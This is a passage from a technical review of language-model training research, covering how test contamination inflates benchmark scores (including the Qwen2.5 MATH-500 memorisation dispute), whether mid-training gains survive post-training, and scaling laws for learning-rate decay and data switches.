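gain = score on the full test − score on its clean part.

Suppose the search flags 300 of a test's 1,000 questions. If the model answers 240 of the flagged questions and 350 of the other 700 correctly, it scores 59% on the full test and 50% on the clean part, so the estimated gain is 9 points. To check whether this could be chance, Singh and colleagues divide the gain by the standard error for a clean part of that size, here 1.9 points, which gives 4.8. They calculate this ratio for many thresholds, from counting any match to requiring that a match cover most of the question, and choose the threshold with the highest ratio.

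For the largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain was 25 points on BBH, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 each on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA (another common-sense test). The Pythia models gained only about 2 to 8 points, partly because their training data contained fewer matches. On GSM8K and MATH, some Llama 1 models had a significant gain but no Pythia model did, even though a loose matching threshold could flag up to 90% of a test as present in Pythia's data. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from leaked text as long as they still have room to improve. Bordt and colleagues also found a larger effect in larger models. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of each question added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

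These estimates may be too high, because the flagged questions can be easier than the rest. In the example above, suppose the model would have answered 180 of the 300 flagged questions correctly without the leak. Its true score would then be 53%, so the inflation is 6 points, not 9. If the flagged questions are harder, the estimates may be too low. Choosing the threshold that gives the clearest difference may also raise the estimates.

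The method needs a clean part to compare with. For Soofi S and GPQA there is none, since the whole test leaked.

### Spiking the training data

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that developers insert some test questions into the training data at known rates and leave others out. Because the developers know which of these questions the model has seen, they can use them to learn how it behaves on text it has memorised, and then correct its score on the rest of the test.

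The correction starts from how probable the model finds the words of each question and its answer, with most weight on the least expected words. The spiked questions show how to convert this measurement into a probability m that the model has seen a question before. A second language model, whose own confidence indicates how hard the question is, provides a probability c that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question then counts as

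m·c + (1 − m)·y.

When m is 0.8 and c is 0.5, a correct answer counts as 0.6 instead of 1. An answer that the model has probably not memorised counts nearly in full. A simpler version uses only m and gives less weight to questions that the model has probably seen.

Wei and colleagues tested these corrections on a pair of 8-billion-parameter models from the Hubble family, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The models had the same training, except that one model's data also contained test questions, in up to 256 copies. The other model's score is therefore the clean score, without the leak. They drew many small tests from MMLU, in which 30% of the questions had leaked, and measured how far each estimate was from the clean score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. For the estimated performance gain, Wei and colleagues flagged questions using the model's own word probabilities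 rather than an n-gram search.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Clean part only (estimated performance gain) | Spiking, m only | Spiking, m and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
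| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

With one copy of each leaked question, the uncorrected score was already nearly right, and dropping suspicious questions made it much worse. This is another reason to doubt large performance-gain estimates for text that occurs only a few times in the training data. With many copies, correction helped a great deal, unless the leaked questions were unusually easy, in which case the uncorrected score was almost right and every correction made it worse. When hard questions leaked, the uncorrected error was 29 points out of a possible 30, so the model must have gone from failing nearly all of them to answering nearly all correctly. Even the best method in the paper, which relied on the second model alone, was off by 10.5 points.

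The simpler correction worked with only ten spiked examples, but predicting the missing answers took several hundred. Passages from Wikipedia could often replace test questions. The main weakness is that Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies, so their results don't show whether the method would detect a paraphrased leak like the one in QA-base. And if models forget questions they saw early in training, spikes spread over all of pretraining would be a poor guide to a leak that occurred only during annealing.

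### New questions and the dispute over Qwen2.5

Evaluators who can't see the training data can write a new test. In 2024, Scale AI did this for GSM8K by creating GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems written by people in the same style and at about the same difficulty. A model with real mathematical ability should score about the same on both tests, while one that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. Scale AI's researchers reported drops of up to 8 points and signs of overfitting in several model families, but little or no drop for many of the strongest models. With about 1,200 questions in each test, a difference of less than 4 points could be sampling error. The comparison also measures only familiarity with particular questions, because practice with the GSM8K format would raise both scores.

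A dispute over Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models began in 2025 with a strange result in reinforcement learning. Rulin Shao and colleagues had rewarded a model's answers at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH test questions. Llama models hardly benefited. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the questions before. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

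| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (science and mathematics) | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

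Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, it answered only 2% correctly. Llama rarely completed the MATH-500 questions, so their wording can't simply be easy to guess. These results are strong evidence that the Qwen models had trained on the questions, probably together with solutions. The mathematics model, which Alibaba trained further on mathematical text, recalled more than twice as many questions as the general model, so much of the memorisation may have happened during that later training.

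We can't tell from this result how much MATH-500 overstates Qwen's ability. The inflation is the share of questions the model memorised multiplied by the share of those it couldn't have solved otherwise. If it could have solved 70% of the memorised 54.6%, its score would be about 16 points too high. Wu and colleagues also found signs of real ability. On randomly generated arithmetic, which can't have been in the training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved beyond the best of 16 initial attempts when it was rewarded for accurate answers, but Llama did not.

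People also disagree about what the random rewards did. Shao and colleagues think they bring out useful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Wu and colleagues think they help the model retrieve memorised answers, because random rewards gave no reliable improvement on the new arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat template. The Qwen base models did far worse with the official template than without it, and training mostly brought the mathematics model back to the score it already got without the template.

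A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. It also reports that Minerva Math was one of the two tests on which random rewards changed Qwen's scores most. Memorisation alone can't easily explain this, since Qwen completed almost none of the Minerva Math questions in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. The Qwen team does not appear to have replied publicly.

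### Inflation and the size of the jumps

Measured inflation ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 points, depending mainly on how many copies of the test questions a model has seen and how recently. The most relevant figure for mid-training is probably the 17 points that OLMo 7B gained from four fresh copies of whole tests. The direct estimates for GSM8K are lower, at up to 8 points from the comparison with GSM1k and 1.3 points in Meta's analysis of Llama 3 405B.

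Inflation of that size cannot explain the largest jumps on GSM8K. Subtracting 8 points from the LLM-jp model's gain would still leave 28, and OLMo 2 7B gained 43 points on questions that its developers had set aside. A leak could produce such a jump only if the model saw most of the test many times shortly before the evaluation. The LLM-jp team used only the GSM8K training questions, and OLMo 2 also improved substantially on versions of the problems with new numbers.

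Contamination is much harder to rule out for smaller gains. A moderate leak could account for the 7 or 8 points the Databricks model gained on MMLU and GSM8K. Contamination could also explain Soofi S's 11-point rise on GPQA-Diamond. A single paraphrase of each question, seen about once, would probably have added only a few points, but Droste and colleagues don't say how many paraphrases of each the model saw.

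## Models with and without mid-training after the same post-training

If mid-training only teaches the form of a test, a model without it should catch up to a model with it after both get the same post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models did catch up, but they compared finished models from many developers. The MiniCPM comparison found that most of the lead from the new data remained after fine-tuning, but it covered only two models. Later experiments are better controlled, and most still find a lead. The interpretation of that lead depends on whether the control model got ordinary text, more fine-tuning or nothing in place of mid-training.

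### Small models with matched fine-tuning

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, using the Pythia architecture. Every model was trained on 128 billion tokens, so all models of a given size used the same compute before fine-tuning. The control models were trained only on web text from C4, while the others switched partway through to a mixture of C4 and one special kind of data.

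| Special data | Share of the mixture | Start of the mixture | Special tokens by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | After 13 billion tokens | About 23 billion |
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 12% | After 42 billion | About 10 billion |
| FLAN (instruction-like data) | 5% | After 84 billion | About 2 billion |
| General knowledge and dialogue | 20% | After 84 billion | About 9 billion |
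| Better web text | 20% | After 84 billion | About 9 billion |

The starting points differ because the researchers didn't want to repeat any data. As a result, the code mixture took up 90% of the run, far longer than any mid-training stage described so far.

They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets: 5,000 Python functions, the GSM8K training problems, science questions from SciQ, and LIMA, a set of 1,000 varied requests with answers. Each model went through the data four times. The table shows the loss of the 1-billion-parameter models on held-out examples, averaged over five repeats.

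| Data before fine-tuning | Python | GSM8K | SciQ | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 2.174 | 0.942 | 1.858 | 3.316 |
| With code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 1.873 | 3.315 |
| With mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 1.876 | 3.310 |
| With FLAN | 2.174 | 0.942 | 1.856 | 3.316 |
| With general knowledge | 2.174 | 0.943 | 1.856 | 3.315 |
| With better web text | 2.175 | 0.943 | 1.857 | 3.314 |

Only two of the 20 combinations changed the loss by more than 0.02. Code lowered perplexity on Python by about 25%, and mathematics lowered perplexity on GSM8K solutions by about 9%. The benefit is specific to the domain and largest in the two domains that web text covers least.

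The GSM8K result is evidence against format familiarity being the whole explanation. The control model had been fine-tuned on thousands of GSM8K solutions but still predicted new ones less well. FLAN, which offers general practice at answering questions, made no difference, although the models saw much less of it than of mathematics or code. However, four passes over 7,500 problems is little practice compared with the 600,000 problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, so more fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. The result also measures loss on written solutions rather than accuracy, and loss depends on how well a model predicts a solution's usual wording as well as its arithmetic.

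### Proximity advantage

Liu, Neubig and Xiong predict these gains from how much the special data resembles the fine-tuning data. They define the proximity advantage of a mixture M for a target dataset T as

PA(M → T) = prox(M, T) − prox(C4, T).

A positive value means that the mixture is closer to the target than ordinary C4 is. To calculate prox, they count how often each token occurs in the two datasets and combine three standard measures of overlap:

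prox = 0.4 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × Jaccard index + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon similarity.

The Jaccard index is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both datasets divided by the number that occur in either. The other two measures compare token frequencies. A mixture with 20% code counts as 20% code and 80% C4, so diluting the special data lowers its score.

For the 70-million-parameter models, proximity advantage had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. The relationship was weaker in larger models. At 1 billion parameters, only two gains were clear, and both were predictable from the dataset names. The measure also ignores word order. Shuffling every word in a set of worked solutions wouldn't change its score, so it can't show whether a mixture teaches reasoning or just vocabulary.

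Why should a closer starting point still matter after fine-tuning? The paper's theoretical argument concerns forgetting, which it measures as the rise in loss on general text during fine-tuning. Under simplifying assumptions, including plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η,

forgetting ≤ −η Σ ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + L·η·(J_T(θ₀) − J_T*).

J_P is the loss on general text, J_T is the loss on the target data, and θₖ is the weights after k updates. J_T* is the lowest possible target loss, and L limits how sharply J_P can curve. The first term grows when the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that learning the target damages general prediction. The second depends on how far the target loss has to fall to reach J_T*. Mid-training lowers J_T(θ₀), the target loss at the start of fine-tuning, which shrinks the second term and so limits how much fine-tuning can damage general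 prediction.

This is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't guarantee less forgetting. But after GSM8K fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model with mathematics had a lower C4 loss than the control (3.018 against 3.134), even though the control had trained on more C4. For code, the difference was negligible (3.070 against 3.075).

### Mixing, switching and the starting point

Developers could also switch to the special data entirely. Liu, Neubig and Xiong tested this on their two smallest sizes. These are the losses at 160 million parameters after fine-tuning:

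| Data before fine-tuning | Python | C4 after Python | GSM8K | C4 after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Special data mixed with C4 | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Special data only, late in the run | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mixture did better on both the target and general text with about half as much code, 23 billion tokens compared with 45 billion. But the starting points differ again. The complete switch to code came after 83 billion tokens, when the learning rate had dropped to about a third of its peak. The switch to mathematics came after 105 billion, when the rate was about a tenth of its peak. The mixtures began much earlier, at higher rates, so part of their lead may come from timing, for the reasons Luo and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues give.

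A further test varied both the share of code and the point at which it was introduced. With an early start, 80% code gave the best result on Python, but when code was introduced after 105 billion tokens, 80% did substantially worse than 10%. The researchers suggest that a model loses plasticity, the capacity to adapt to new data, as training goes on. The low learning rate would explain why late code helps less, but it doesn't easily explain why more late code would do harm. Repeating the test at a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

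### Larger models and harder tests

Runwal and colleagues compared existing models of up to 24 billion parameters with and without mid-training, using reinforcement learning as the post-training. Their mid-training mixture contained web text, mathematics, code, science and some chat. Much of the mathematics, code and science consisted of long worked solutions. The mathematics and code tests are harder than GSM8K. The mathematics average combines MATH-500 with two years of the AIME competition, and the code average combines two sets of programming-contest problems. "General" is the average of six older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

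| Model | Mathematics | Code | GPQA-Diamond | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 | 66.2 → 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 | 62.8 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 | 60.9 → 60.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 | 75.0 → 69.5 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 | 71.4 → 68.8 |

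General performance declined, although the paper describes it as preserved. Mistral Small lost 5.5 points. Granite's average looks stable only because its GSM8K score jumped, and it lost an average of 3.2 points on the other five tests. Granite also lost most of its ability to find information in long documents. Its score on RULER, which tests this ability, fell from 59.1 to 6.5 for texts of 128,000 tokens after mid-training on mathematics and code. Averaging the weights with the base model and training briefly on long texts brought the score back to 42.2.

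Some of the scores also depend heavily on the prompt. In the main evaluation, mid-training raised Nemotron-H's score on MATH-500 from 49.5% to 76.6%. But when Runwal and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions to 200 of the same problems, the base model scored 66.6% and the mid-trained one 61.6%. For Nemotron-H, mid-training seems mostly to have changed how the model answers when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. Granite's score, by contrast, still rose from 16.9% to 75.5% with the step-by-step prompt.

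### The same reinforcement learning from two starting points

Next came the test that matters most here. Runwal and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on four base models and on their mid-trained versions. For Granite, they describe the remaining differences in round numbers:

| Lead of the mid-trained Granite model | Mathematics | Code | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.8 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
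| After reinforcement learning | About 37 | About 14 | About 5 |

Reinforcement learning hardly reduced the lead in mathematics, and the lead in code grew. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B stayed near zero on AIME without mid-training, although they improved modestly on MATH-500 and code. Nemotron-H made some progress on AIME, perhaps because its pretraining data contained more mathematics. (IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* gives 29 to 42 points as the lead over models with reinforcement learning alone. In the paper, those figures are the average scores after both stages.)

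The comparison was uneven, however. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model finds, and the researchers chose the math problems using the mid-trained Granite model, keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The base model would almost never have solved such problems, so it had very little to learn from. For science, they kept every problem that the mid-trained model solved at least once, and the base model nearly caught up. OrbitLM improved greatly on MATH through reinforcement learning without this kind of mid-training, so an easier set of problems might have helped the Granite base model much more.

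The control also was not trained on the 27 billion tokens, so the two versions differ in total compute. A fairer control would have trained on the same solutions in post-training, before reinforcement learning. Some of the mid-training data came from collections intended for post-training. Mid-training lengthened Granite's typical answer on the 200 MATH-500 problems from 120 to 2,254 tokens, so the model had learned to write long solutions, which supervised fine-tuning can also teach.

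Another comparison in the same paper has better controls. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained three models on two mixtures of about 27 billion tokens, one with science and one without. They then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning, which included science problems. These are the scores on GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Before, without science | Before, with science | After, without science | After, with science |
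|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 36.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.0 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 41.8 |

The versions mid-trained on science data finished 11 to 16 points ahead, and every lead grew during reinforcement learning. Llama's rose from 1.5 points to 11.3, so anyone who tested only the mid-trained checkpoints would have concluded that science data barely helped it. Familiarity with the format can't easily explain the final leads, because both versions practised science questions during reinforcement learning. It may explain some of the earlier scores, since several were below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

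If Granite's base model really finished only about 5 points behind, it scored about 46% without any mid-training, 10 points better than the version mid-trained on mathematics and code. In that case, the science data may have partly prevented damage from the rest of the mixture. There is no sign of this with Llama or Mistral, since reinforcement learning on their base models lowered the GPQA-Diamond score.

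### What the weight changes show

Mid-training changes a model much more than reinforcement learning does. In Granite, mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights by at least 1%, whereas reinforcement learning changed about 4% of them by that much. Relative to the size of the weights, the overall change was 17.5% in mid-training and 0.03% in reinforcement learning, a ratio of nearly 600. The model's internal activations on the same texts were almost identical before and after reinforcement learning.

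The changes in the weights don't establish that mid-training builds the abilities and reinforcement learning only refines them. How far the weights move depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, whatever the model learns. Reinforcement learning changed the base model and the mid-trained one by almost the same amount, but with very different results in mathematics. The mixtures with and without science also moved the weights equally far, but in quite different directions (the cosine similarity of the two changes was 0.52), and only one of them prepared the model well for science. A change of format could also move most of the weights slightly, and a small change can matter a great deal, as when Granite gained 22 points on GPQA-Diamond during reinforcement learning.

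### Domain data before fine-tuning

If mid-training on a domain's data gives a model a better starting point, adding that data even earlier might help more. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. They trained some models only on general text. For others, up to 5% of the tokens came from one specialised field: symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each field had only about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant repeating them about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same field.

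The models already trained on data from the field ended with a lower loss on held-out text, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The control needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. On a multiple-choice version of MATH, the early data raised scores by as much as 6 points.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on repeated passes through the specialised data until its loss on held-out text stopped falling, and they tuned the learning rate for each. The control still didn't catch up, because it began to memorise the data after about five passes. A model trained on the same text 33 times during pretraining memorised less in fine-tuning, probably because those earlier repetitions were mixed with general text. Fine-tuning for longer on the same small dataset therefore doesn't close the gap, though fine-tuning on more new data might.

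The researchers recommend adding domain data as early as possible. Their own results limit this advice to datasets of sufficient size. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than repeating them from the start. With 3 million, the model overfitted even then. (The experiment also casts some doubt on proximity advantage. Measures of token overlap did not rank the three fields by how much they gained. Only the control's loss after fine-tuning did.)

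Early placement worked better in the 2026 experiment, but Feng and colleagues' model did better on GSM8K when the same material came at the end. The timing of the tests may explain the difference. Feng and colleagues tested the base model directly, when it had just trained on the late data, while the 2026 experiment tested models after fine-tuning on the domain. Fine-tuning gives every model recent training on the domain, so it may remove this advantage of late placement and leave the benefit of longer exposure. If so, developers who choose a schedule by base-model scores will place data too late for the finished model. Fine-tuning both of the Nvidia models identically would test this explanation.

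### Replaying general data

Training on general text later, in place of other general text earlier, can even improve results on the target domain. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were target data and the rest were C4. They varied only the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule, so every run used the same compute. They report each improvement as data efficiency, where a factor of 2 means that the weaker method would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

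| Comparison | Code | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training instead of fine-tuning | 9.92 | 6.37 | 2.77 |
| Fine-tuning with replay instead of without | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.87 |
| Mid-training with replay instead of without | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Mid-training with replay and some earlier target data, instead of neither | 1.53 | 2.49 | 4.80 |

The first row is the most informative about why mid-training beats fine-tuning. Both methods used the same target data at the end of an equally long run. In fine-tuning, the learning rate had already fallen and had to rise again, and the optimiser lost its stored averages of past gradients. In mid-training, the target data arrived during the decay at the end of one continuous schedule. So a large advantage can come from how the optimiser handles the data, even when the data is the same. This supports the suspicion that the learning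 rate explains part of MiniCPM's gain from moving instruction data into the decay.

Replay helped most when all the target data came at the end. When three-quarters of the code had appeared earlier, replay no longer helped. This fits the experiment with music and proofs, where a model learned a small dataset better when general text surrounded it, whether early or late. It also fits the poor results of switching to code entirely.

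Kotha and Liang found smaller benefits in 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replay raised success in web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. In these tests, however, they added the replayed text to the target data, so the runs with replay were longer.

### Would more post-training close the gap?

If a mid-trained model still leads after both models receive the same post-training, format familiarity can't be the whole explanation, provided the post-training included enough practice with the format. The model without mid-training might still catch up with more training. To test that, it needs additional post-training, or at least the same total compute as the mid-trained model.

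In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling the fine-tuning data did not fully make up for leaving reasoning data out of pretraining. A model pretrained without reasoning data improved by 7.39% with twice as much fine-tuning data, but it remained 3.32% behind the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. The remaining gap was smaller than the gain from doubling, so the result leaves open whether even more fine-tuning data would close it.

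In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared different ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on difficult tasks unlike those in training. Mid-training therefore helped even when total compute was held fixed, a control that the PRISM comparison lacks.

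A test on Olmo 3 also suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on what a model has already learned. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same post-training to several pretraining checkpoints of the 7B model. The models wrote instructions for everyday goals, and another model checked them for serious mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning added 3 to 5 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the checkpoint a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 to the one at the end. If post-training had only taught the format, the early checkpoints should have gained about as much as the late ones. But the experiment varied ordinary pretraining, so it supports the general principle without testing mid-training specifically.

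Very heavy post-training can replace most of the benefit of pretraining on a single benchmark. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model with no pretraining solved 51% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, after extensive fine-tuning on code. A pretrained model of the same size solved 60%. Enough fine-tuning can probably also replace much of the benefit of a short mid-training stage. But models without pretraining that were trained only on mathematics did poorly on code, and those trained only on code did poorly on mathematics. Two models could therefore score nearly the same on a benchmark in the post-training domain even though one is far more limited.

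Mid-training can also add little to a model that has already been through it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that any amount of supervised mid-training lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base. Alibaba had already given the Qwen3 models a long late stage, so another may only have moved this model away from a data mixture that suited it better.

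## Why earlier checkpoints do not predict the jump, and what predicts it better

Developers measured all of these gains after the late stage had finished. Two Databricks models trained only on the ordinary mixture allow a rough test of whether earlier scores could have predicted them. GSM8K accuracy was 10.16% after 0.5 trillion tokens and 14.71% after 1 trillion, a gain of 4.55 points from doubling the training text. A run that switched to curated data for its last 200 billion tokens reached 22.97% after 1 trillion tokens in total. If every further doubling added another 4.55 points, the ordinary mixture would need about 3.5 trillion tokens to reach the same score.

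The HumanEval score fell from 18.02% to 17.23%, so there was no upward trend to extrapolate, yet the run with curated data reached 23.40%. On MMLU, the shorter run scored 24.70%, which is chance level. Nobody could have predicted from that score that training on twice as many tokens would bring 35.69%, or that the late mixture would bring 42.59%.

A line drawn through two separate runs is imprecise. Given sampling error alone, the true gain per doubling on GSM8K could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points, so the estimate of 3.5 trillion tokens could be anywhere from 2 to 17 trillion. Blakeney and colleagues also relied on only a few runs. They fitted a straight line to the error rates of Meta's three Llama 2 models against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. Their own baseline models fell on this line for MMLU, and the late mixture brought the longer run's error rate below it without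 any extra compute.

### Four reasons why the trend fails

A trend in past scores can be used to estimate how a model would score after more training on the same kind of text. Extending the Databricks line means assuming that the last 200 billion tokens resemble the first 800 billion. Once developers change the mixture, the line is a forecast for a control run that keeps the original mixture, rather than for the actual run.

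A high learning rate also keeps a checkpoint's scores below what the model would reach after the rate decays. In the river-valley account, this happens because the high rate keeps the model above the valley floor. The Ling-mini and OLMo 2 results suggest that the effect is a few points, too small to account for the largest jumps. It explains none of the difference between the Databricks branches, which shared a learning rate schedule.

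Accuracy can stay near chance until the model has learned the answer format. Before then, the score is about 25% whether the model is close to improving or far from it, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. OLMo 2 1B was still close to chance on MMLU just before its score rose 17 points.

Finally, the gain depends on how well the new data matches the model, which earlier scores don't measure. The clearest evidence is the Databricks run without mathematics, which had the same earlier training as the ordinary 10% run but ended 9.1 points lower on GSM8K. A forecast based only on earlier scores would be the same for both runs, so it must be wrong by at least 4.5 points for one of them. On MMLU, the minimum error is 6.7 points. Proximity advantage is an attempt to measure the match from word counts, but what the model has already learned matters too. Meta found that the GSM8K training questions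 helped its 8B model but not its 405B model.

### Laws for the loss during a decay

The effect of the learning rate is the easiest part to predict. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss after s updates:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂.

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to that point, and L₀, A, C and α are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The first two terms give the slow fall in loss as training goes on. S₂ stands for the additional drop during a decay:

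S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·λ^(i−k),

where i runs over all updates so far and k over the updates up to i. Each cut in the rate adds to S₂, but with a delay, because the loss keeps moving in its old direction for a while after the rate changes. With λ = 0.999, half the benefit of a cut arrives within about 700 updates. Raising the rate again makes the difference negative and pushes the loss up.

For a model with 594 million non-embedding parameters, Tissue and colleagues obtained

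L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂.

For a run of 60,000 updates at their peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a linear decay to zero over the last 6,000, the formula gives a loss of 2.744 at the start of the decay and 2.672 at the end. S₂ accounts for 95% of the drop. At a constant rate, the model would need about 314,000 updates to reach 2.672. A forecaster who extrapolates from the checkpoint before the decay, without accounting for the decay, would therefore overestimate the training length needed by a factor of five.

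Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula's constants on two runs of 20,000 updates, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the whole loss curve of 60,000-update runs under other schedules, including one that raised the rate again several times, which neither fitted run had done. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 at a loss of 2.7, which is less than a tenth of the drop in the example. The formula also predicted that a cosine-shaped decay would beat the decay curve 1 − √u if the decay took up half the run. New training runs confirmed this, contradicting a published claim that 1 − √u is better at every decay length.

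*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* extends this approach. Its formula has a separate term for model size and computes the decay term differently, so that it varies less with batch size:

L = L₀ + λ_S·S^(−α_S) + λ_N·N^(−α_N) + λ_M·M.

S is again the summed learning rate, N is the number of parameters and M measures the decay. Constants fitted under a cosine schedule predicted the loss under warmup-stable-decay, and vice versa, with average errors of 0.23% to 0.80% for models of 50 to 500 million parameters. Across model sizes, the error was below 2%, but it was measured on curves used in the fit, and 2% of a loss of 2.7 is three-quarters of the drop in the example above.

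The same paper offers a possible reason why developers disagree about the best decay length. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the best share of the run, in percent, was about 6 × 10⁵ × T^(−0.946), where T is the total number of updates. This gives 35% for 30,000 updates, 11% for 100,000 and 4% for 300,000. Because the exponent is close to −1, the best decay has almost the same absolute length in all three cases, roughly 10,000 to 12,000 updates. If that holds for other models, a rule like "decay over the last 10%" would be right for only one run length. These optima are estimates from the fitted formula, for one model and one batch size.

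*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) describes another formula for whole loss curves, including those where the learning rate changes suddenly. All of these laws predict loss, not accuracy, and they apply only when the training data stay the same, which Tissue and colleagues list as a condition. A developer could use one to predict the loss of a control branch on the old mixture, but it would help little in predicting a jump on GSM8K.

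### A law that includes the change of data

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, removed the first of these limits by adding a term for the switch to new data:

ΔL = B·(1 − (1 + E·S₁′)^(−β)).

S₁′ is the sum of the learning rates since the switch, and B, E and β are constants to fit. The term starts at zero, changes quickly and then levels off at B. B is negative for text like the new data and positive for text like the old data, since the model ends up worse at the old kind than it would have been without the switch.

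They tested the law on models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained first on ordinary web text and then on a collection rich in specialist knowledge. When they kept the learning rate constant and made the switch at several points in pretraining, the curves of ΔL nearly coincided. Model size made no visible difference either. A developer could therefore measure the shift once, early in a run or on a small model, and use it to forecast the effect of a later switch. Mixing web text into the second collection reduced the shift, and the law can also describe that reduction.

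A checkpoint's current loss can be a poor guide to how well it will train on new data. In one result, a checkpoint that had not yet gone through a decay looked worse than a fully decayed one, but reached a lower loss on the new data after further training. Wang, Tissue and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open models also release a version from before the decay.

How much the loss drops during learning-rate decay also depends on the data. Wang, Tissue and colleagues needed different decay constants before and after the switch in data mixture, and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports a similar dependence for models trained on both text and image captions. When the mixture contained little text, those models predicted text worse, but the decay recovered a substantial part of the deficit. A constant fitted on the old mixture may therefore mispredict even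 the part of the gain on the new mixture that comes from the learning rate.

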